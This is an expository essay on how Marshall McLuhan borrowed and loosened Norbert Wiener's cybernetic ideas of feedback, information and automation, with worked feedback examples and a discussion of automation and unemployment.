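# Marshall McLuhan and Norbert Wiener's Cybernetics: Feedback, Information and Automation

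## Wiener's cybernetics and how McLuhan came to it

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian professor of English who became famous in the 1960s for his books about media, especially *Understanding Media* (1964). Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McLuhan had read Wiener by March 1951, when he wrote to him, and he later used Wiener's vocabulary of feedback and information to explain automation and electric technology. He often used these words more loosely than Wiener, who gave them exact meanings. How much McLuhan took from cybernetics depends on how closely he kept to those meanings.

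Wiener, a child prodigy, entered Tufts University at 11, took a Harvard doctorate at 18 and joined MIT at 23, according to Larry Hardesty's *Norbert Wiener's earlier work may prove more important* (2011). In 1948 he named his new field cybernetics, from the Greek word for steersman. MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011) quotes his definition of it as "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a version for general readers, followed in 1950. McLuhan read this first edition, which Wiener rewrote heavily for 1954. Newmedia (2006), a contributor to the nettime mailing list, calls the two editions "practically different books" in the thread *cybernetics and the Internet*, and adds that very few people seem to have read the first.

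McLuhan came to cybernetics from literature, though he had entered the University of Manitoba in 1928 as an engineering student and then switched to English and philosophy. His 1943 Cambridge doctorate was on the Elizabethan writer Thomas Nashe. According to *McLuhan to Innis 1951 (1)*, on the research blog McLuhan's New Sciences, by 1951 he had taught at St Michael's College in Toronto for five years and was only then publishing his first book, *The Mechanical Bride*.

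### Feedback, homeostasis and the servomechanism

Feedback means returning a system's result to its input so that the result changes what the system does next. Take a heater, able to cool as well as warm, with a target of 20 degrees. At each step it moves the room's temperature by k times the gap to the target:

new temperature = old temperature + k × (20 − old temperature)

If the room starts at 10 degrees and k = 0.5, its temperature goes to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and approaches the target of 20. With the same loop and target but k = 2.5, it goes to 35, then −2.5, then 53.75. Each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − k, so the gap shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2. When k is exactly 2, the temperature swings between 10 and 30 degrees forever.

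Both heaters use negative feedback, in which the correction opposes the deviation and, if its strength is right, reduces it. Positive feedback pushes the same way as the deviation and enlarges it. With k = −0.5, a room at 10 degrees drops to 5 and then to −2.5. A system's deviations can therefore grow because the correction points the wrong way, or because it points the right way but is too strong for the delay between one reading and the next. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener identified the second kind of failure in the human body too, in patients with damage to the cerebellum whose hand overshoots its target, swings back and overshoots again. Anyone who argues that feedback will produce balance therefore needs to explain how strong the correction is and how late it comes.

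Homeostasis is successful self-correction in a living thing, which keeps a variable such as body temperature within limits. A servomechanism is a device that uses feedback to make its output follow a set or changing target. A ship's steering engine is an early example, and Wiener had it in mind when he named cybernetics after the Greek word for steersman. The helmsman turns a light wheel, and the engine compares the position of the heavy rudder with that of the wheel and drives the rudder until the two agree. People choose the ship's course, just as they choose the heater's target of 20 degrees.

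### Information and weak signals

In ordinary speech, information means facts or news. Wiener and the engineer Claude Shannon made it a quantity that depends on how improbable a message is. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If eight messages are equally likely, each has probability 1/8 and carries 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. A message that had a 99 per cent chance of coming carries about 0.0145 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, the information in independent messages adds up. Two of the eight-way messages in a row form one of 64 possible pairs and carry 6 bits.

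The measure does not depend on what a message is about or how it affects the person who receives it, so three bits of a weather report count the same as three bits of verse. This is a great merit for an engineer trying to use a cable's full capacity, but a teacher of literature might not consider it one.

The amount of information a signal carries is also separate from its power, and Wiener thought this separation had changed industry. *Wiener on the Vacuum Tube* (2016), published by McLuhan's New Sciences, reproduces a 1950 passage in which he explains that a vacuum tube lets a small voltage control a large current. Engineers could now work out a pattern of behaviour at energy levels below those in an ordinary radio set, where losses hardly matter, and then use a chain of amplifying tubes to impose it on something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill. The fine details of control no longer had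 to be built into the heavy machinery. Wiener added that design passed from the skilled shopworker to the research laboratory.

### Deutsch's pamphlet and the letter to Innis

The earliest written evidence of McLuhan's contact with cybernetics concerns Karl Deutsch (1912–1992), a political scientist at MIT who applied Wiener's ideas to society. On 26 February 1951 Harold Innis, a Toronto economic historian who had turned to the history of communication, wrote to McLuhan that he was interested in McLuhan's remarks on Deutsch and "your pamphlet". McLuhan's New Sciences prints the letter in *Innis to McLuhan February 26, 1951*. Innis apologised for answering late, so McLuhan must have had the pamphlet by the start of 1951 and may well have had it in 1950.

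The identity of the pamphlet matters a little because it shows what kind of cybernetics reached McLuhan. An editors' note in the anthology *Essential McLuhan* identifies it as a paper on self-governing organisations that Deutsch wrote for a 1951 conference and published in 1953. The blog McLuhan's New Sciences, in a group of posts that includes *Deutsch on Christian complementarity* (2016), objects that the conference met in September 1951, months after McLuhan and Innis had read the pamphlet. It proposes "Higher Education and the Unity of Knowledge", a 1948 talk published in 1950. They could conceivably have read an early draft of the conference paper, but the 1950 paper fits better because McLuhan told Wiener he had read Deutsch's "discussion of communication and education".

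The blog suggests that the go-between was Sigfried Giedion, the Swiss historian of architecture and technology. McLuhan had met him in St Louis in 1943, and in 1949 he reviewed Giedion's *Mechanization Takes Command*, a history of how machines entered everyday life. Giedion was a visiting scholar at MIT in 1950, alongside Deutsch and Wiener, and his papers in Zurich include an offprint of the 1950 paper. It is only a reasonable guess that he sent a copy to McLuhan in Toronto. Another friend, the management consultant Bernard Muller-Thym, followed automation and corporate communications closely and could also have pointed McLuhan to Deutsch.

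The surviving version of McLuhan's letter to Innis, dated 14 March 1951, is a rewrite that he made for mimeographing. It is partly a manifesto for a new school of communication studies that would draw on the arts. Near the end, he proposed posting a single sheet weekly or fortnightly to a few dozen people in different fields. In William Kuhns's transcription for the McLuhan estate, he hoped for "a feedback of related perception from various readers" that would set up a continuous flow. He was therefore using Wiener's word two weeks before he wrote to Wiener, but loosely, to mean little more than "response". Replies would come back to the sender, but McLuhan mentions no target or deviation, and he does not say that the replies would change the next sheet.

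In the same letter, which the blogger steve fly (2013) posted in full as *Letter to Harold Innis from McLuhan*, McLuhan criticises the school he was borrowing from. He complains that Deutsch's pamphlet is "thoroughly divorced from any sense of the social functions performed by communication", and that Deutsch never studies a particular case and has a technician's interest in power without concern for its effects. He says the fallacy of the "Deutsch-Wiener approach" is its failure to recognise the traditional arts as "the essential type of all human communication". He calls the approach "dialectical" and says that, because it came out of technology, it offers no view beyond technology. Dialectic here is the logic of the medieval schools, the art of abstract argument, which his thesis on Nashe had set against the older arts of grammar and rhetoric.

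The charge of indifference to society is the weakest of these. If the 1950 paper is the right one, Deutsch devoted a section of it to early Christianity, arguing that its demand for empathy with the poor and lowly opened channels of communication on which later science depended. He restated the saying about "the least of these" in terms of information, as an operation on one person that takes effect in another. The argument may be far-fetched, but it is plainly about what communication does in a society. The charge would fit Wiener even less, and McLuhan does not quite make it against him. According to *Norbert Wiener* in The New York Review of Books, Wiener resolved after the atomic bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public about the new technology. His article "A Scientist Rebels" appeared in *The Atlantic Monthly*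 in January 1947.

McLuhan's complaint about the arts is stronger. His example is the newspaper page as the French poet Stéphane Mallarmé saw it. Unrelated stories from around the world lie side by side, and their arrangement affects readers in a way that no single story would. McLuhan concludes that modern communication tends toward "participation in a process, rather than apprehension of concepts". He had found a real gap, because the measure −log₂ p leaves out the reader and so cannot capture this kind of effect, which poets had been thinking about for eighty years. But he also asserts in the letter, without argument, that art is the model for *all* human communication. That does not follow, and Wiener's theory also had to cover messages between a thermostat and a furnace, which have no audience.

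### The vacuum tube and the poem

On 28 March 1951, two weeks after the rewritten letter to Innis, McLuhan wrote to Wiener. The tone is warmer, but he repeats the complaint that the arts had reached these ideas first, this time presenting it as an offer. *The vacuum tube, "the ballet of electrons"* (2016), published by McLuhan's New Sciences, contains the longest available extract. McLuhan tells Wiener that the electron valve embodies a principle which the poet Arthur Rimbaud discovered in 1870, and that Wiener's pages on the tube in heavy industry are "an exact description of the poetic techniques of Joyce and Eliot".

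The physical half of the comparison is a vacuum tube, in which a heated electrode, the cathode, gives off electrons. A second electrode, the anode, attracts them when its voltage is positive, so a current crosses the gap. A wire mesh called the grid sits between the two. A small change in the grid's voltage greatly changes how many electrons get through, so the large current copies the shape of the small signal. If a one-volt change at the grid produces a twenty-volt change at the output, the tube has a gain of 20. The extra energy comes from the power supply, and the signal only controls its release.

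In the poem, the small signal is an allusion, a few words or an incident that calls up an earlier work. McLuhan tells Wiener that allusion used as "situational analogy" enormously amplifies the power of small units while remaining very precise. He adds that Joyce and Eliot cut rhetoric and direct statement for the reason Wiener gives about the mill, that control no longer has to operate at the level where the power is. In an essay on the novelist John Dos Passos from the same year, McLuhan gives the example of Joyce's *Ulysses*, which parallels Homer's *Odyssey* throughout, so that "the low-current of immediate incident" controls the accumulated force of the past. A quarrel in a Dublin pub stands in for the Cyclops's cave, so Joyce doesn't have to make the quarrel itself grander.

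This analogy is good up to a point. In both cases, something small controls a large effect whose force comes from elsewhere. The maker can make fine adjustments, because revising a phrase takes little effort, as does changing a grid voltage. Both also depend on their outside source. A reader who has never heard of Homer sees only a quarrel in a pub, just as a tube without its power supply produces no output.

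The analogy becomes inexact when it comes to quantities, since anyone can measure the gain of a tube but the "energy" of a past culture has no unit. Readers also vary more than tubes of one type do. And Joyce changes the *Odyssey* for anyone who has read *Ulysses*, whereas the signal on a grid leaves the power supply as it was. McLuhan was also inconsistent about which part was the signal and which was the power supply, though an engineer could not swap the two. In the Dos Passos essay, the past is the power supply and the present incident is the signal. But in a letter to the poet Ezra Pound of 12 June 1951, which Kuhns includes in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, the tube taps a huge reservoir by "picking it up as a very weak impulse" and then amplifies it. There the past is the signal, and the poet boosts it "for current use".

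McLuhan's analogy between the tube and the poem also contains no feedback, since nothing in his account returns from the output to the grid. Engineers did build tubes into feedback loops, and Wiener cared about them partly for that reason, but in March 1951 McLuhan was interested in amplification and the separation of control from power. From this he concluded that there can never be a dichotomy between the highest procedures of the arts and those of the sciences in any one age. A single parallel is weak evidence for such a broad claim, which the blog traces to Giedion.

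Wiener was a reasonable person for McLuhan to explain T. S. Eliot's method to, since he and Eliot had corresponded. MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021) lists a few letters from Eliot to Wiener, and the literary scholar Heather Love traces biographical and intellectual links between the two men in *Cybernetic Aesthetics* (2023).

The only known letter between the two men is from McLuhan, and no reply from Wiener has come to light. McLuhan's New Sciences says they corresponded in 1951–52 but quotes nothing from Wiener. The finding aid to McLuhan's papers, Social and Cultural Archives' *H. Marshall McLuhan* (1987), lists no file for Wiener, and its alphabetical list of correspondents goes from Roger Widness straight to Jerome Wiesner. This suggests that Wiener didn't reply but doesn't prove it, since a single letter can easily end up in a miscellaneous file. MIT has also put Wiener's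 correspondence online in dated folders such as *Correspondence, 1950 June 17-30* (2023), and a carbon copy of a reply could still turn up there.

McLuhan still used the vacuum tube as an analogy. In 1954 he wrote that an Eliot poem applies the grid circuit of a radio directly to "the charge of meaning". He developed the analogy most fully in a 1955 essay, "Radio and Television vs. The ABCED-Minded", which McLuhan's New Sciences excerpts in *Poetry as circuit control*. By then his emphasis had shifted from the tube's amplification to its gap. A tube breaks the conductor and makes electrons leap across, and McLuhan says metaphor likewise needs a leap from one situation to another. He then describes Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* as a circuit, with Here Comes Everybody as the cathode, Anna Livia Plurabelle as the anode, Earwicker as the grid and the readers as the main circuit.

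McLuhan's engineering had not improved. He describes a signal that triggers the full current, which then flows until the anode turns negative, as in a gas-filled switching tube. A few lines later he describes the faithful copying of a wave, which is what an amplifier does. The literary comparison is just as loose, because Here Comes Everybody and Earwicker are the same character, who thus serves as both cathode and grid. It is wordplay and does not explain how Joyce's book works. In another piece of 1955, "Historical Approach to the Media", McLuhan extended the tube comparison beyond poetry. He wrote that radio and television had moved the whole range of human expression out of the wire and into the tube, and so given it the freedom that metaphor and words already had.

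## Feedback and information in McLuhan's account of automation

By 1964 McLuhan had applied to the factory an idea he found in Wiener's account of the vacuum tube, that a weak signal can control power from another source. The idea runs through "Automation: Learning a Living", the last chapter of *Understanding Media*, where he now adds feedback. He argues that automation will free people from narrow, repetitive jobs, and he dismisses alarm about unemployment as "folly".

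He doesn't set the argument out in order, but it has five steps:

1. Mechanization breaks a process into pieces and puts the pieces in a series, as an assembly line does with the building of a car.
2. Electricity joins the pieces at once. McLuhan writes that it "ended sequence by making things instant".
3. Feedback adds "an information loop or circuit" to what had been a one-way flow. A machine can then respond to its surroundings, and the fixed sequence ends.
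4. Electric power does not dictate the task, so one machine can do many tasks if its instructions change.
5. Work therefore becomes the handling of information. Specialized jobs disappear, and broader roles and continual learning replace them.

The fourth step is close to Wiener's point about the steel-rolling mill. McLuhan's example is the telegraph, which uses the same wire and current for a message in French as for one in German. He adds that in older machinery "the power and the work done were always in direct relation", as with hand and hammer or steam and piston. This is an overstatement, since Wiener names the steering of ships by a steam steering engine as an exception.

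McLuhan described the first two steps in terms of the senses in a paper for a Washington symposium in November 1964, which Dechert published in *The social impact of cybernetics* (1966). In *Cybernation and Culture*, McLuhan (1966) writes that the key to automation lies in the gap between "the specialist, visual world and the integral, auditory world". He thought that print trains the eye to take one item after another, while the ear picks up sounds from every side at once. In *Cybernetics and Human Culture*, McLuhan (1964) adds that cybernation seems to lead back to "the tribal world of integral patterns". The contrast between eye and ear is hard to accept as it stands, because a listener has to hear the words of a sentence in order and a viewer can take in much of a painting at a glance. Even a correct theory of the senses would not explain how a machine keeps its output on target.

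### The tailpipe machine

The chapter's best factory example is a machine that makes car tailpipes. It is about the size of two or three office desks, with a control panel the size of a lectern. It uses general-purpose grippers, benders and advancers rather than dies or fixtures made for a particular pipe. It can make eighty different tailpipes in succession from lengths of ordinary pipe, as quickly and cheaply as eighty of the same kind.

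McLuhan compares this flexibility with that of the human hand, and says that "electric feedback, or dialogue pattern" distinguishes such a machine from older ones. But he doesn't describe any part of the machine that measures the pipes. It could push a pipe forward by a set distance, bend it by a set angle and go on to the next without checking whether the bend was correct. Stored instructions are enough to explain the variety of pipes. In the early 1800s, weavers using Joseph Marie Jacquard's loom could similarly change the pattern in the cloth by changing a chain of punched cards.

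Feedback would matter if the metal varied. A stiffer pipe might spring back further after bending, and a machine that measured the angle could bend it again until the angle was right. But the tailpipe machine, as McLuhan describes it, supports his fourth step and barely supports the third.

### Electricity and feedback apart

McLuhan treats electric speed and feedback as parts of a single change, but each can exist without the other. Comparing four machines shows what each contributes.

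| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Without electricity** | Belt-driven screw machine | Watt's steam governor |
| **With electricity** | Motor on a fixed program | Self-correcting lathe |

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine ran too fast, two balls spinning with it flew outward and upward, moving a lever that partly cut off the steam. Wiener notes that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed this method mathematically in 1868. Machines could therefore respond to their own results long before factories had electric motors.

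An electric motor set to move a conveyor for four seconds, stop for ten and repeat will carry on even if a part jams. Wiener says a computer's tape of instructions may likewise be "completely predetermined". A computer can also revise its tape using what happens during the run. Both kinds of computer run on the same electricity at the same speed, but only the one that revises its tape responds to events.

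In *Cybernation*, the social scientist Donald Michael (1962) describes an automatic lathe that has both. It measures each part as it makes it, resets the cutting tools to compensate for wear, and replaces them when they wear down to a set limit. Suppose wear makes each part 0.001 mm wider than the one before. Without correction, the 101st part would be 0.1 mm wider than the first. If the lathe measures each part and corrects for the wear before cutting the next, the error stays near 0.001 mm.

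Wiener says that the screw machine turns out screws in quantity "without serious human intervention", though it makes no special use of feedback or of the vacuum tube. A belt from a steam engine could drive it. A factory owner can therefore replace workers with a machine that repeats a fixed sequence.

These cases count against the second and third steps as McLuhan states them. Feedback lets a machine respond with or without electricity, and an electric machine that lacks feedback still follows a fixed sequence. A more modest claim survives, that electricity made feedback much easier to use widely, which is a large change even if it did not end sequence. Wiener thought that feedback and the vacuum tube together had made possible "a general policy" for building automatic machines of every type, where before there had been only isolated inventions. Watt's governor regulates one quantity on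 one engine, whereas a computer can take electrical readings from thermometers, photoelectric cells and thickness gauges.

Even a machine with feedback works in sequence. A lathe has to cut a part before it can measure it, and measure it before it can reset the tool. Feedback makes the next step depend on the result of the last one. In the automatic car factory Wiener imagined, a computer controls the "sequence of operations". McLuhan's statement that electric speed "has ended the assembly line in industry" was wrong in 1964, and car makers still use assembly lines today.

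### Whether speed improves control

McLuhan goes further and says that electric speed "constitutes 'organic unity'", the kind of coordination found in a living body. Speed helps when a controller acts on old readings. With k = 1 and a target of 20 degrees, the earlier heater brings a room from 10 degrees to 20 in one step and keeps it there if it acts on the current temperature. If every reading arrives one step late, the temperature goes from 10 to 20, 30, 30, 20 and 10, and keeps swinging. A wire fast enough to remove the delay would stop the swinging.

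Faster feedback would not help if the delay came from the room itself, because the air takes time to warm however quickly the thermometer responds. It also would not help if the correction were too strong. If the heater with k = 2.5 ran ten times as fast, it would overshoot by just as much at each step and reach dangerous temperatures in a tenth of the time.

Wiener had a working demonstration that a machine with electric signals and feedback can still go out of control. Henry Singleton built a small three-wheeled cart at MIT, at the suggestion of Wiener and Jerome Wiesner, with two photoelectric cells, an electric motor and a steering mechanism. They called it the Moth when it steered toward light and the Bedbug when it steered away. Wiener reports that when the amplification was too high, the cart still sought or avoided the light, but in oscillations that "grow ever larger".

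Wiener also compared automatic control with a nervous system, but more exactly. *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an excerpt from his 1948 book, describes the computer as the central nervous system of a particular apparatus. Photoelectric cells or thermometers serve as the apparatus's sense organs, motors do the work, and gauges send readings of the motors' performance back to the computer. McLuhan calls the global electric network an extension of the human nervous system but names no such parts, so it is hard to say what the network controls or how anyone would know it was failing.

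McLuhan partly recognised the difficulty. He says that electric speed-up "requires complete knowledge of ultimate effects", and that disrupting one part of an interdependent system can be fatal to the whole. Both remarks suggest that a faster, more closely connected industry would be harder to control, which doesn't fit well with his confidence in organic unity.

### What McLuhan meant by information

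*Understanding Media* opens with the example of the electric light, which McLuhan calls "pure information" and "a medium without a message". In Wiener's sense, however, a light that never changes carries no information. The measure is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the state observed. A lamp that everyone knows will be on has a probability of 1, so seeing it on conveys 0 bits. If an observer thinks the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, seeing which it is conveys 1 bit.

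McLuhan means that electric light changes what people can do, whether they use it for brain surgery or for baseball at night. He is right, but this is an effect of the light on social life, and calling it information does not explain it.

In the automation chapter, McLuhan uses "information" to mean at least three things, including the readings and instructions in a control system, the knowledge a person gains by learning, and electricity itself, which he calls "sheer information". He is also inconsistent about energy. He first says that in a feedback system the source of energy is separate from the handling of information, which agrees with Wiener, but soon afterwards he says that light is a kind of energy "identical with information and knowledge".

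This looseness undermines the fifth step. When a thermometer sends more readings to a computer, the factory handles more information in the first sense, but nobody has learned anything or gained a job. McLuhan moves from the first sense to the second without argument. He would need evidence that automated industry creates demand for roughly as many educated people as the number of workers it dismisses. Instead, he says that senior executives have to learn new skills in middle age, and that teachers were already the largest group of employees in the United States and "may well become the only group".

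McLuhan later attacked the engineers' model directly. The mathematician Warren Weaver had written an introduction to Shannon's theory for general readers, and communication scholars adopted its diagram of a source that sends a message through a channel to a receiver, with noise as interference. In *Laws of Media*, which his son Eric completed and published in 1988, McLuhan objects that this model treats communication as a pipeline, following the content from one end to the other and leaving out the surroundings, which for him include everything a medium does to its users. He had made the same complaint about Deutsch and Wiener in 1951. It is fair against anyone who takes the diagram as a full account of human communication, but less fair to Shannon, who had said at the outset that meaning was irrelevant to his engineering problem.

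The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco made the opposite complaint, that McLuhan had lost the engineers' distinctions and needed them. In his 1967 essay "Cogito Interruptus", Eco objected that McLuhan uses "medium" for the channel, the code and the message alike. In telegraphy, the channel is the wire, the code is Morse and the message is something like "arriving Tuesday". McLuhan's list of media includes electric light, which is usually a channel, and the alphabet, which is a code. "The medium is the message" could then mean that a channel changes society or that a code shapes thought, and each claim needs its own evidence.

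McLuhan could answer that he was interested in large social effects, which may well not follow an engineer's categories. That defence works for electric light but not for automation, where the engineer's distinctions affect the result. Two factories can have the same wiring and the same computer, yet one repeats a fixed tape while the other corrects itself, and knowing that the medium is electric isn't enough to tell them apart.

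### Jobs, roles and the letter to Reuther

In his first chapter, McLuhan calls the loss of jobs "the negative result" of automation and says that on the positive side automation "creates roles for people". A job in this sense is a fragment of a process, such as tightening the same bolt all day, while a role involves a person in the whole of the work. He expected "paid learning" to become the main form of employment and the source of new wealth.

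McLuhan describes the kind of work that will remain after automation but says little about how much of it there will be. One of his examples is a machine for making light bulbs that combines the work of several earlier machines and needs only one attendant. If ten people worked on the earlier machines, the attendant may have a broader role than any of them had, but the other nine still need an income. McLuhan does not say who will pay them to learn. He also compares automation's effect on people with the car's effect on the horse, which the car released from labour into entertainment. The number of horses in America had collapsed by then, so the comparison suggests a worse outcome for workers than he seems to have intended.

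Wiener was already worried in 1949 that automation would replace workers. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, in a letter that circulates online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A large corporation had asked him whether to start making servomechanisms. He would have recommended a cheap, small, fast computer that took readings from instruments, moved output shafts and checked their position through further sensors. He expected this to lead to "the factory without employees", and he refused to advise the company.

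Refusing was not enough, because other people would have the same idea. Wiener proposed that the union take part in producing the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas, Wiener would support that too. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace its workers quickly.

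Wiener expected the new machines to replace at least routine judgment, as the earlier industrial revolution had replaced muscle. In economic terms, he compared an automatic machine to a slave and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". But he thought corner groceries and garages would be too small, or their work too varied, for such machines to pay. By the 1954 edition he was a little more hopeful, because he had met business managers who took the danger seriously.

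Like McLuhan, Wiener thought that the end of repetitive factory work might eventually be good, since it could give people the leisure for "full cultural development". But Wiener thought the outcome depended on who owned the machines and how fast they were introduced, while McLuhan wrote that the changes brought by automation "have nothing to do with ideologies or social programs".

Wiener had the better of this argument. The tailpipe machine works the same way whether its savings go to shareholders, customers or a retraining fund, but where they go matters a great deal to a worker who has lost a job. Even *Marshall McLuhan and the future of work in a world of information* (2011), a sympathetic essay by a union educator, concedes that it is difficult to refute the charge that McLuhan overlooked political economy. The essay also records that Reuther's union used *The Mechanical Bride* in its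 education newsletter in 1951 to help members analyse advertising and shop-floor relations.

### The cybernation debate

Many people were already arguing about the same question when McLuhan published his forecast. In 1962, Michael had introduced the word "cybernation", derived from Wiener's "cybernetics", to cover both automation and computers. He expected great gains in efficiency but gave most of his report to the problems, including unemployment in factories, service industries and middle management.

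McLuhan seems to have drawn on this literature as well as on Wiener. Michael quotes the management consultant John Diebold, who calls automation a way of "thinking as much as it is a way of doing", and McLuhan attributes almost the same words to "those involved in automation". Michael also writes that engineers can "fly" aircraft on computers before anyone builds them, and McLuhan gives the same example, with "fly" also in quotation marks. He may have read Michael or found both the remark and the example in a common source. Either way, much of the material in the chapter that resembles Wiener could have reached McLuhan second-hand.

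Müggenburg and Pias (2014), in *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?*, also connect McLuhan with the automation debate, and note that he appeared at conferences with Diebold. McLuhan writes of "what automation and cybernetics imply" in the symposium paper they cite, so their claim that he used only the word "cybernation" and never "cybernetics" is too strong. Their main comparison, between McLuhan and Leon Bagrit, is useful. Bagrit, a British computer manufacturer, said in his 1964 BBC lectures that automation's one real purpose was to help people become "full human beings". On this view, machines take over whatever is routine and leave people with what is properly human. Müggenburg and Pias doubt that routine is so inessential, because habits of body and mind help to make people who they are.

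Other participants addressed the question of money, which McLuhan left open. *The Triple Revolution*, a manifesto that economists, journalists, industrialists and others sent to President Johnson in 1964, also looked forward to an economy of abundance. But according to Müggenburg and Pias, it called for a basic income, public housing, an education programme and tax reform to get there.

Michael's report also weakens McLuhan's claim that automation is "decentralist". Both men saw that electric communication lets a company spread its plants over a wide area, and Wiener had already suggested that small electric motors made a return to cottage industry possible. But Michael points out that managers can coordinate and control the scattered plants "from still another place", so decisions may stay at headquarters or even move there from the plants.

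*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* relates that Wiener's approaches to labour leaders frustrated him and never led to the joint planning he wanted. It also reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in a first wave of automation, but that automation did not raise overall unemployment nearly as much over the long run. Bailey writes in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. His prediction held for car workers but not for the economy as a whole, at least on the timetable he gave. McLuhan's forecast that paid learning would become the dominant employment has not come true either, and teachers are still a small minority of American workers. His more modest remark that one set of skills would no longer last a lifetime is easier to defend, since people who lose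 their work to a machine often have to learn something else.

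## Self-regulation, human servomechanisms and machine autonomy

In the last chapter of *Understanding Media*, McLuhan describes machines that regulate themselves and people who are free to learn. The fourth chapter, "The Gadget Lover", is gloomier. It describes people who have adjusted so completely to their tools that they serve those tools. McLuhan calls such people "servomechanisms", a term he borrows from engineering.

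### The numbed user

For McLuhan, an extension is any technology that enlarges or replaces a human limb, sense or faculty. The wheel extends the foot, clothing extends the skin and electric media extend the nervous system.

McLuhan argues that when heavier loads or a faster pace of life strain part of the body beyond its capacity, people hand its work to a tool. He calls this "autoamputation", because the body gives up one function to protect the nervous system as a whole. The wheel, for example, takes over from overburdened feet. But it does their work much more intensely than feet ever did, and the nervous system can bear this new strain only by going numb. The other senses then settle into a new balance. Numb users do not see that the tool is part of themselves or notice how it has changed them, so they adapt to it and end up serving it.

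McLuhan argues that "self-amputation forbids self-recognition" and illustrates this with the Greek myth of Narcissus. In his reading, Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself, and the reflection numbed him until he became "the servomechanism of his own extended or repeated image".

The history behind the wheel example is doubtful. McLuhan says that writing and money sped up trade, and that the heavier loads then led to the wheel. Wheeled vehicles are about as old as writing, but nearly three thousand years older than coins.

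McLuhan's evidence for numbness includes a dental device called the audiac. The patient puts on headphones and turns up the noise until the drill no longer hurts. This suggests that flooding one sense can dull pain, but a wheel or a clock doesn't flood any sense. The patient also knows that he is wearing headphones. McLuhan needs evidence that people fail to notice a change in themselves, and a higher pain threshold doesn't show that.

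Wiener wrote about extensions in the same year, and he did not think numbness was inevitable. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he describes artificial hands for amputees. Electrodes pick up signals from the muscles left in the forearm, and these signals control motors that move the fingers. Such a hand has no feeling, but engineers could put pressure gauges in the fingertips and connect them to vibrators on the skin of the stump, so that the wearer would learn to feel what the hand touched. He adds that people also build prostheses for parts they never had, such as the ship's propeller, which does the work of a dolphin's flukes. This is very close to McLuhan's idea of extension, but Wiener treats the loss of feeling as an engineering problem that feedback might solve.

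A weaker version of McLuhan's claim is plausible. People often miss slow changes in their own habits, and someone who has always worn a watch may not realise how often she looks at it. But this is an observation about habit, and it allows exceptions. McLuhan himself allows some, saying that artists see the effects of a new medium and that the meeting of two media can break the trance.

### Where the idea of balance came from

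The authorities McLuhan names for equilibrium in the chapter are medical, although its talk of equilibrium and servomechanisms makes it look like applied cybernetics. One is Hans Selye, who developed the theory of stress. Selye's essay on stress appeared in 1953 in the first issue of *Explorations*, a journal McLuhan helped to edit, and McLuhan's New Sciences' *Psycho-dynamics (the medium is the message)* records that McLuhan cited it in the eighth issue.

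The other is the physician Adolphe Jonas, whose *Irritation and Counterirritation* came out in 1962. *Jonas on 'Jimmy'*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, sets passages from the book beside *Understanding Media*. Jimmy was an overworked patient who took five to ten aspirins a day for headaches that his doctors could not explain. Jonas theorized that the brain will not tolerate too much stimulation, so it dulls the senses and tightens the muscles around the skull, in what he calls an "autoamputative process". McLuhan's key word therefore also comes from medicine. He admits that neither Selye nor Jonas meant to explain technology, and it was McLuhan who extended the idea from headaches to the invention of the wheel.

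McLuhan also knew of an older source, the French physiologist Claude Bernard. Full-Stack Media Ecology's blog essay *Marshall McLuhan* quotes an article on education, written between 1962 and 1964, in which he credits Bernard with the method of removing or suppressing an organ to see how the others change. McLuhan calls the new balance that follows "closure". *Proxemics and Prosthetics* traces his use of the word to the British zoologist J. Z. Young. It notes that Young was speculating and was not discussing extensions of the senses, whereas McLuhan turned the idea into a universal rule.

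Bernard held that a living body keeps its internal conditions steady. The American physiologist Walter Cannon built on this idea when he coined the word "homeostasis", and Wiener's collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth had worked with Cannon. McLuhan and Wiener could therefore have drawn their ideas of bodily balance separately from the same physiology, so McLuhan's version cannot be attributed to Wiener alone.

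The two versions also differ in that homeostasis returns a feverish body to 37 degrees, while McLuhan's closure does not restore an earlier state. He writes that "Sensation is always 100 per cent", with only the proportions changing. If sight rises from 50 to 60 per cent of the total, the other senses must fall from 50 to 40 for the sum to stay at 100, but no correction returns sight to 50. He calls the result "fairly predictable", yet he also says that television made Europeans more visual and Americans less so, because their senses had different proportions to begin with. He gives no way to measure those proportions in advance, so it is hard to see what effect of television would have counted against his claim.

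### The canoe, the horse and the clock

McLuhan writes, "By continuously embracing technologies, we relate ourselves to them as servomechanisms." His examples are an American Indian and his canoe, a cowboy and his horse, and an executive and his clock. These examples are not equally good, because a servomechanism needs a target and a way to sense how far it is from that target.

The clock example fits best. Suppose an executive has a meeting at ten, and at 9:55 he is still ten minutes' walk away. He compares the time with his position and doubles his pace. He really is correcting an error, which he measures by the clock. Even here, somebody else may have set the meeting. An employer who fixes the working day uses the clock to control the staff, and it would be odd to say that they serve only the clock.

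A paddler in a canoe chooses where to land, watches the bow drift and corrects it with the paddle, so he is the steersman. The canoe does limit him, since it will tip over if he stands up carelessly, but adapting to a tool's limits is different from following a target that the tool supplies. A horse is an intermediate case because it may have a destination of its own and may carry a dozing cowboy back to the stable.

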